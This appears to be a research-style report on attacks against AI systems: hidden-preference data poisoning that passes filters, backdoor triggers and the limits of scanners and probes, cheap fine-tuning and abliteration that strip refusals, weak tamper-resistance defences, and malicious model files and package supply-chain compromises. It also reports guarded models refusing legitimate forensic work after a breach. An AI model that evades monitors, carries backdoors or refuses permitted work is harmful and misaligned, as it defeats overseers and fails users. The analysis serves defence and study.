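Anyone can try to poison pre-training data, because anyone can publish on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, equal to about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that their 250 documents made up in the largest run. But this is what Banerjee and Aarne call a "spray and pray" operation, in which the attacker has little control after publishing. Filters may remove the documents, the developer may not select them, and later training may weaken their effect.

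Post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets to turn the pre-trained model into an assistant. Poisoning them usually requires an insider, who may be able to read the filters and write examples that pass them. The insider can also choose the planted behaviour more precisely, and less training follows that might remove it. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web text, but that is a guess about private practice, and staff can read through a small dataset more easily.

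Outsiders can also tamper with private data. Souly and colleagues note that companies often collect fine-tuning data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Banerjee and Aarne add that a company may train on its users' thumbs-up ratings, and attackers can give bad answers a thumbs-up.

### Filters and records of origin

A data filter has to catch nearly everything if 250 documents are enough. Suppose it catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. For 250 to get through, the attacker must plant

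250 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 250,000 documents

At 1,680 tokens each, the 250,000 documents would make up 0.00042% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne get 0.00029% from a similar calculation because they assume shorter documents. Both percentages assume that 250 documents would still suffice for a model of that size if there were no filter. If the filter caught 99% of the documents instead of 99.9%, 25,000 would be enough. The 99.9% filter does at least force the attacker to publish a thousand times as many documents, which makes the attacker easier to notice.

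False alarms are also a problem. If clean documents are as long as poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 155 million clean documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would discard about 1.5 million to remove 250 poisoned ones.

These calculations also assume that the poison looks suspicious, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) produced poison that doesn't in *Phantom Transfer*. They had one model answer everyday questions while secretly favouring a person, country or religion, and removed every answer that hinted at the preference. A typical remaining answer describes an API as "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The table compares how two filters performed on this data and on an older kind of poison that contains a made-up trigger word. The AI judge in the table was not told how the attack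 worked.

| Filter | Trigger-word poison caught | Clean examples flagged in that dataset | Hidden-preference poison caught | Examples flagged in a fully clean dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual word frequencies | 100% | 0% | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| AI judge | 100% | 6.0% | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |

The word filter did about as well as chance at detecting the hidden preference, and the AI judge flagged clean data more often than poisoned data. Even a judge given the target and the method caught only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned data. Detection was low partly because the researchers had already run the same AI model over the data and deleted whatever it flagged.

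Rewriting every answer in the training data with another model helped somewhat. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Ronald Reagan in answer to 80% of questions about its favourites when trained on the original pro-Reagan data, and 60% when trained on the rewritten version. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, the figure fell from 78% to 24%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the second one, but models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

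This attack needs far more access than planting 250 web pages does, because the attacker would have to supply a large part of a fine-tuning dataset, as an insider or a data vendor could. In the main experiments, the whole dataset was poison. When clean examples were mixed in, success depended on the percentage of poison, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found, perhaps because this attack has no trigger to separate the poison from the clean examples, so the clean examples counteract it. Draganov and colleagues also made a conditional version, using a dataset that was half poison, in which models favoured Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan.

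Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging where each item of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what anyone did to it afterwards, but they give no error rates. Such a log can expose later alterations and helps investigators trace poisoned data once they have found it. Like a checksum, it doesn't reveal poisoning that happened before the developer made the first record.

For AI-written text, they advise recording which model wrote it, and warn mainly about training a model on its own output. That warning now looks too narrow, because the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer* passed between models from different developers. They also suggest occasionally slipping known bad samples into the data. If these get through, somebody may have disabled or replaced the filter.

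### Testing and inspecting the finished model

Behavioural tests can find a preference that shows all the time. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourites, an AI judge flagged something as off in 100% of the evaluations of poisoned models and 30% of those of a clean model. The method did much worse on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. Petri, a program in which one AI model interrogates another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

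To find a conditional backdoor, testers have to find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well testers can do this by building about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. One method tried about 24,000 tokens in turn, each on about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour followed. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

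However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. If a trigger consists of two tokens from such a list, there are 24,000 × 24,000 = 576 million pairs to test. Three methods that search for triggers automatically, without a list, found only ordinary jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is easy to jailbreak as suspect. This is a reasonable but weak hint, since poor safety training also makes a model easy to jailbreak.

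White-box inspection examines the model's weights and internal signals. Anthropic tested linear probes, simple formulas that score those signals, on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. It trained the probes only on generic examples, such as a model answering yes or no when someone asks whether it is doing something dangerous. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the probability that a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour gets a higher score than one that doesn't.

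That figure isn't a false-alarm rate. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and a probe catches every such prompt but also flags 1% of the others. Staff would then have to check about 10,000 false alarms for each real trigger. The probe also reacts only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to approving it beforehand. The researchers also built the backdoors themselves, and these may be easier to detect than one an attacker has tried to hide.

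Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for a backdoor's trigger by getting the model to reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The test covered backdoors with a fixed output, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's basic idea on a backdoor concerning Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to it.

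Scanners also have difficulty confirming that a model is clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a first trial on three backdoored and five clean models, the scanner labelled clean models "suspicious". Even when inspectors find internal signals that reveal a trigger, removing those signals may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Some signals identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch, while removing certain other signals suppressed the switch.

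A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still restrict what the model does. The agent in *SilentCall* has to make a tool call to send credentials away, and a separate monitor can block that call even if the trigger is unknown. The same monitor would probably miss a subtle security hole in a coding agent's work, because writing code is what the agent is supposed to do.

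## Safety training removed by further training, from 2023

Further training can remove a model's safeguards as well as plant a backdoor, and removing them takes very little data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 US cents, made GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, comply with most harmful requests. The paper also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals. Attackers can therefore use fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and a company adapting a model in a hurry can weaken them by accident.

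### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

Safety training mostly changes a model's answers and leaves its knowledge from pre-training in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over intact abilities. A little more training on a related task brings those abilities back.

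Refusal is also simple to change because it comes down to a yes-or-no decision, which a model probably makes in much the same way whatever the subject. Ten examples of a model complying with different harmful requests have little in common except the compliance, so a model trained on them learns to comply. A method for growing a dangerous virus, by contrast, consists of many separate facts, too many to teach or erase with ten examples.

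The formula for fine-tuning helps to explain why harmless data can do damage too. If θ stands for the model's current weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δ that minimises

−Σ log p(sample answer | request; θ + Δ)

Further training makes the sample answers as probable as it can. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for keeping its other behaviors. If the samples contain no refusals, the model keeps its tendency to refuse only to the extent that the training happens not to change it.

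### Ten examples for 20 cents

Qi and colleagues tested two models. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves, since Meta had released its weights. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where customers upload examples and OpenAI does the training without releasing the weights. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that got a 5, the most harmful score.

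| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, with no harmful content | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

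The starting figures vary because each dataset came with a different system prompt. The obedience figures are the highest the researchers got from several lengths of training. With ten harmful examples, the training adjusted Llama 2's weights only five times.

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday tasks, the kind of data a company might use to make a model more helpful. A single pass of training on either was enough to weaken the model's refusals. Larger training steps or smaller batches than the official guidelines recommended generally made the damage worse, so a developer who chooses these settings carelessly runs a higher risk. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a developer who checked the model with one question about bombs could easily have missed the damage.

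These are old models, and OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards on its service after the researchers reported the problem. GPT-4 also judged whether an answer broke the rules, not whether it would have helped a criminal. However, the fine-tuned models still did ordinary tasks well, so the fine-tuning had not broken them in general.

### From ten examples to one prompt

By 2026 an attacker didn't need to supply any harmful answers. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a common safety-training method to remove safeguards. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a second model scores them. Developers usually reward good behaviour, but the researchers rewarded answers that complied with a harmful request. OpenAI had done something similar to GPT-2 by accident, when a bug reversed the reward.

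Microsoft researchers found that further training on a single prompt was enough to remove the safety training of 15 models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The prompt asked for misinformation and mentioned no violence or illegal activity (Microsoft, 2026), yet GPT-OSS became more willing to comply with harmful requests in every category of a broad safety test. CSO Online's *Single prompt breaks AI safety in 15 major language models* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on that model rose from 13% to 93%. The models kept most of their usefulness on six other tests.

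The attack is harder than the phrase "a single prompt" suggests, because the model has to write many answers and the attacker needs a second model to score them. Microsoft also cautions that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments. The experiment tested what happens when someone tries to remove that training.

Free software now lets people who know nothing about training remove a model's safeguards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, reports that the Financial Times used one such tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tool uses "abliteration", which suppresses the internal signals associated with refusing and needs no fine-tuning on harmful examples. An altered version of Google's Gemma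 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowd and wrote code to steal credit card details. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed Gemma 4's safeguards within 90 minutes of its release.

Those counts are his own, and 13 million downloads could come from far fewer people. The report also doesn't say whether experts checked the dangerous answers for accuracy. But Google did not dispute that the method works, and called it "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

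### Screening the data and re-testing the model

A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the data its customers upload. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through three moderation tools, which flagged only 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. OpenAI's own screening of fine-tuning jobs let all of them through. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible, but it requires reading customers' data, which may be confidential.

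Screening training data with a more capable model doesn't solve the problem of harmless-looking data. Neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tools flagged any of the ten obedience examples. ServiceNow's *Using harmless data to bypass AI alignment* reports the same weakness in a later model, GPT-4o. ServiceNow's researchers defeated that model's safeguards for under $100 with 1,000 harmless examples.

The service can also add examples of refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. Both models were still much less safe than the original.

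For an honest developer, the best defence is probably to test the model again after every customisation, as Microsoft recommends. The test can be very small. After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 16.1% of the instructions. The chance that 20 randomly chosen instructions would reveal at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − 0.161)²⁰ ≈ 0.97

The original model would have failed the same test about 6% of the time. The test takes minutes to run, so a developer who skips it to meet a deadline saves almost no time. A larger test is still worthwhile, because 20 instructions can't cover every category or show exactly how much safety the model has lost.

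Re-testing a model is much less effective when someone has deliberately trained it to pass. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when the trigger was added. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can avoid both the screening and the test.

### Training a model to resist tampering

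Nobody can supervise a downloaded model, so some researchers have tried to make the weights themselves hard to tamper with. The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

They first trained the model to do badly on questions about, for example, biological weapons. Then they repeatedly simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a copy to recover the knowledge, measured how far the attack succeeded, and adjusted the original weights to make it less successful. Overall, the training tries to minimise

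a × (dangerous ability after simulated attacks) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the importance of each aim. How the researchers measured the first term mattered a great deal. With one measure, the model learned to hinder only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. A different measure eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout.

The researchers then attacked the finished model in 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table shows the model's scores on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. RMU is an older method of suppressing knowledge.

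| Model | Biosecurity questions, before attacks | Biosecurity questions, after attacks | Other subjects, before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR held up far better than RMU, but it lowered scores in other subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Few developers would accept that loss in a product. TAR also did little to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

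The protection of knowledge was fragile too. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the original attacks on TAR and on a similar defence, RepNoise. Changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples, could make both defences fail. In two of the RepNoise settings, the worst of five runs left the model almost as harmful as one without the defence. Small changes to the training software, the attack settings or the wording around the test questions also produced very different results.

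An average score hides this problem, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. If a defence survives 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 67% chance of breaking it within five attempts. Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, like the rating that certifies a safe to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They acknowledge that the defences may still make attacks harder.

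More recent work suggests that researchers were also guarding against too few kinds of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised success rates against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The models still contained the dangerous knowledge, so attackers could extract it without fine-tuning them.

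### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and Casper's team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to prevent models from learning about biological threats at all. They removed related documents from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A gentler version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This version used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

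The filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects as an unfiltered one. On the harder form of a biology test, which didn't let them compare the possible answers, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. The attack on Llama 2's refusals took five steps. The two experiments used different models and tests, but the gap gives some idea of how much harder it is to teach a model a subject than to make it stop refusing.

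Filtering also withstood fine-tuning that wasn't meant to remove safeguards. When the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, a rival defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals on dangerous topics, quickly stopped working. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. A hasty developer who trains a filtered model on customer-service transcripts can't accidentally teach it the dangerous knowledge that filtering kept out.

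A determined attacker might still restore the missing knowledge. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that continuing for a few thousand more steps would cost little. They think good training data is harder to obtain than computing time. The dataset and tests they used, which cover only fairly harmless related knowledge, cost their makers more than $200,000. Nobody has shown how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

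The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, and did well on biology questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences held when a model was both fine-tuned and given the passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the passage, so can a person, and the model then adds less. That is true of a simple fact, but less convincing when the model is good at combining and explaining what it finds, an ability the multiple-choice test didn't measure.

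Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model trained without dangerous material might be too naive to notice malicious use. O'Brien and colleagues discuss similar findings from experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. If so, it could keep a model from learning advanced virology but would do little to stop it from writing a threatening letter. The evidence so far comes from small models without chat training, so the method still needs to be tested on a large model.

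### The dispute over open weights

None of these defences reliably protects a model once strangers have its weights, and critics of open release point out that the developer can't take the weights back. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its online service can add a filter the same day. If it has released the weights, it can publish a corrected version, but every old copy keeps working. It also can't watch for misuse of those copies or close an abuser's account. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, so a dangerous ability that appears behind a company's filters may soon be available without them.

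Defenders of open weights reply that closed models require users to trust a few companies. Anyone can download an open model, examine it, keep the same version for years and run it without sending private data elsewhere. Providers of closed models can change them without telling anyone, as Abraham and Bucknall found. Much of the evidence against open models also comes from research on their weights. Tamirisa, Russinovich and their colleagues could test safeguards under attack because they had the weights, and outsiders can't run the same experiments on a closed model unless its owner agrees.

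Open models can also help people defend themselves. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company used an open model for its forensic work because guarded models had refused to help. This work involves reading malicious code and working out what it does, and a model that sees only the code may have difficulty telling an investigator from an attacker.

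Closed providers could meet part of this need by giving vetted defenders less restricted access, as Anthropic already does for some users. But a company under attack may not have time to apply, and a small company may not qualify. Still, a single case isn't enough to show that open models help defenders more than attackers, who benefit from the same lack of refusals.

Open and closed models also differ less sharply than the dispute suggests. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it, and 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning removed its refusals. OpenAI could at least have tightened its checks or withdrawn the service, while Meta could do neither with Llama 2.

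Developers should therefore decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do with its refusals removed, since somebody will probably remove them within hours. The Irish Times quotes a person close to Meta as saying that the company assesses its open models' capabilities before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient mitigation. In a 2026 commentary, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls for testing models' resistance to abliteration before release, and for obligations on the companies that run such models for customers. Resistance tests are useful, but the record of TAR suggests that a good result could give false comfort.

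### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of this effort is misdirected. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on who uses it and for what, which is information the model doesn't have. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for anything bad.

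Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project is due and ask the reader to open the attached plan, as thousands of honest employees do every day. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so it can't refuse the fraudster without refusing everyone else too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, as email filters do. They would also judge a model by how much risk it adds beyond that of search engines and other existing tools.

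The argument explains several of the results above. Refusals are an unreliable defence even without tampering, because a criminal can divide a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. They can also block legitimate users, as when guarded models turned Hugging Face away. An email filter works equally well whether the fraudster used a closed model, one with its safeguards removed, or no model at all.

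It is weaker where there are few defences outside the model. Email providers have had decades to learn to block phishing, and a fraud that gets through usually harms a limited number of people. No comparable filter exists for a new pathogen, and a single failure could kill millions. Some output is also harmful whoever asks for it, such as the stories of child sexual abuse that the altered Gemma 3 wrote.

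*Deep Ignorance* complicates the argument further. It found that a model's ignorance of advanced virology can survive a good deal of tampering. Such a model is less dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so its ignorance looks very much like a safety property of the model. But the same model answered the virology questions when it was given a page with the relevant information, so its ignorance protected people only as long as that information was hard to find elsewhere.

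## Malicious model files and software dependencies, from 2022

Opening a downloaded open-weight model can harm the computer, because some kinds of model file run code as they load. The software around a model carries a similar risk, since developers install most of it from public collections to which strangers can upload. An AI system's supply chain is all the outside code, data, models and services that go into it. An attacker who gets malicious code into the supply chain doesn't need to jailbreak the model, because the code runs with the permissions of the program that loaded it. Those permissions may be enough to rewrite the system prompt, skip the call to a classifier or replace the weights.

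### How a model file can run code

Weights are numbers that could be stored as a plain table, but many developers save them with pickle, a feature of the programming language Python that can store almost any object in a running program. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. Most are simple, such as creating a list or adding a number to it, but some call a function chosen by whoever made the file. That function might just arrange numbers into a table, but in a malicious file it can run system commands while the model is still loading. The model may then work normally, so the user has no reason to suspect the file.

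Other formats have the same weakness. The security company JFrog reports in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that models saved with TensorFlow Keras can contain code in a component called a Lambda layer. Some models come with their own Python scripts, which the loading software runs if the user sets an option to trust them.

Malicious code in a software package can spread further, because other packages depend on that package. When a developer uses a program such as pip to install a package by name, pip also downloads every package it requires, and every package those require in turn. The developer may never have heard of a library four levels down the chain, but its code runs with the same permissions as the developer's own code.

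### PyTorch and the unclaimed name, December 2022

PyTorch is a free framework for building and running AI models. Its developers publish a "nightly" version with the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly version for Linux required a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own server. They had not registered that name on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. If pip, Python's package installer, finds a package of the same name in both places, it installs the one on PyPI. Someone uploaded a malicious torchtriton there, and people who installed the Linux nightly version with pip between 25 and 30 December got it instead of the real one.

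According to PyTorch's notice of 31 December, the package sent out the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It did this only when a program loaded the triton component, which PyTorch didn't do by default. The stable version was unaffected. The notice did not state how many computers were affected. Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

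PyTorch took a shortcut by using a private package name without reserving it on PyPI, the public package index. It fixed this by renaming the package and registering a dummy package on PyPI under the new name. It could have registered a dummy for the original name at the start with almost no effort.

### About 100 models on Hugging Face, February 2024

JFrog scanned new models on Hugging Face several times a day, and by February 2024 had found about 100 that contained working malicious code. Most of this code did something harmless, such as opening the calculator, to prove that it could run. JFrog thinks researchers and people hunting for bug rewards uploaded most of these files. Best of AI's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, puts the number of truly malicious models at 10.

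One file, from a new account, opened a reverse shell, which lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. The shell connected to a South Korean research network, so this may also have been an experiment, though a reckless one. JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake passwords and let it connect, but no commands arrived and the connection ended after a day.

Users complained about a related model, and Hugging Face blocked it after several reports. JFrog takes the complaints as a sign that the model had victims, but a user can find malicious code in a file without having run it. JFrog documents no theft. It also sells a product that blocks such models, so it had a reason to make the danger sound serious.

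Developers used pickle because it saves a whole model in one step, and users loaded the files without checking them. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked suspicious ones as unsafe, but left them available for download. JFrog's researchers uploaded a test model that got past the scan.

More recent counts are much higher, but they include suspicious instructions that are not necessarily attacks. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them (roughly 1.3%). *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a stricter search by the scanner MalHug, which found 91 malicious models.

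### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program send requests to many AI providers through one interface. Programmers download it about 3 million times a day, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). Yang and colleagues point out that malicious code in a gateway like this can sit in the path of every request.

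Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attacks on both packages to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy, and the compromised copy could read the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, and three days later they did the same with Telnyx, another popular package.

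Both versions of LiteLLM searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that one version ran its malicious code only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The other included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even during installation, so a developer's passwords could be stolen without the developer ever using LiteLLM. A bug made this version launch endless copies of itself. FutureSearch, whose researcher Callum McMahon discovered the attack, thinks the bug led to its discovery.

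Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a similar period of about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI should know when it quarantined the files, but none of the three sources explains the difference. Download counts also don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems may install a package many times a day, sometimes on machines that hold no secrets. Nobody has published a total for the stolen credentials, which work until their owners replace them.

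In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), acknowledge three shortcuts. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, so the Trivy scanner could read passwords it did not need. Those passwords were permanent. The build system also did not specify a version of Trivy, so it ran the compromised one.

Many of LiteLLM's users had also taken the last of these shortcuts. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. These included 383 packages whose upper version limit was too high to exclude them. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were safe because the company had specified exact versions of the software inside it.

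The attackers stole credentials and apparently did not change how AI models behaved. But stolen credentials can let an attacker change a model's settings later, and a tampered release can also contain new instructions for a model, as a release for Amazon's coding assistant Q did in 2025.

### A stack of 48 projects

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), of the Swedish university KTH, measured how much outside code an AI system relies on. In April 2026, there was no agreed list of what such a system contains, so they assembled a reference stack. They listed the jobs that software does in an AI system, from collecting data to serving answers, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documented its use in production. This left 48 projects, with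 at least one for every job.

They then used each project's own package manager to find the packages it required, and the packages those required in turn. The 48 projects directly required 4,664 packages, and including indirect dependencies brought the total to 11,508. The projects themselves contained 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages that came with them added 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

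The total is a poor guide to how much of this code any particular company uses, since a company might use far fewer than 48 projects. The count also omits indirect dependencies for projects in C and C++, so the stack contains more code than the total shows. The more telling finding is that about 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure, such as the software that packages programs and monitors servers. A compromise there can affect data collection, training and the finished product at once.

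Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI systems lack four properties, including verifiability, which means that an outsider can establish that a file is what its producer claims. Outsiders can often verify ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and checking that the result is identical. But training a model twice gives different weights, partly because processors add numbers in varying orders and round the results. If a computer rounded each sum to a whole number, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. Such differences accumulate over millions of training steps.

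Versioning lets an operator record a working combination of parts and return to it. For example, a company might set its filters to suit the requests that a provider's model tends to refuse. If the provider replaces the model and doesn't keep the old version available, the company has to run its filters with a model they were never tested with.

A system is observable if people can notice a change in its behaviour and trace it to the part that changed. Ordinary software often crashes when two parts don't fit, but an AI system with a badly set filter keeps giving plausible answers. If its engineers edit the system prompt, adjust the filter and rebuild the document index in the same fortnight, they may not be able to tell which change caused the problem.

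Traceability means being able to list everything used to make a model and everything made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on that data, but no software could produce a list of them.

Cesarano and Monperrus measured the size of the stack but did not test the 48 projects for these properties. They use arguments and examples to support their claims about the four gaps. The verifiability gap is the hardest to close because it comes from how training works. A company could close much of the observability gap for its own components by recording which versions of the prompt, filter and model produced each answer.

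### Safer files, fixed versions and hashes

The simplest defence against malicious model files is a format that has no place for code. Hugging Face introduced one, Safetensors, in 2022. A Safetensors file contains a header describing the tables of weights, followed by the weights themselves, and the loader reads this data without executing any of it. PyTorch also has a restricted mode for loading pickle files, but *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* found that few people used it because it doesn't work with every older file.

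Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (October 2026) found them in 9.3% of recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face. One file was downloaded 7.2 million times a month, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 2,998 of the files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of repositories containing pickle files were still rising. Developers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old copy beside it, and repositories with both had 1.7 billion downloads a month. These download figures overstate exposure to pickle files because they don't show which copy people loaded.

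The process of converting models to Safetensors also needs protection. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the security startup HiddenLayer showed how to compromise Safetensors by starting from a malicious PyTorch model. A file in a safe format can also contain backdoored weights, because weights are just numbers.

For software packages, the equivalent first step is to fix, or "pin", the version of each one so that a new malicious release is not installed automatically. LiteLLM's download rate suggests that many users do not do this. The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute over PyPI's longer period, compared with roughly 1,700 a minute for all versions in a normal week. PyPI concluded that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was latest.

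A version number doesn't verify a file's contents, so a careful developer also records a hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same value. A lock file lists every package with its version and hash, and the installer rejects a file that doesn't match. PyPI warns that pip freeze, a popular command for listing installed packages, records versions but no hashes.

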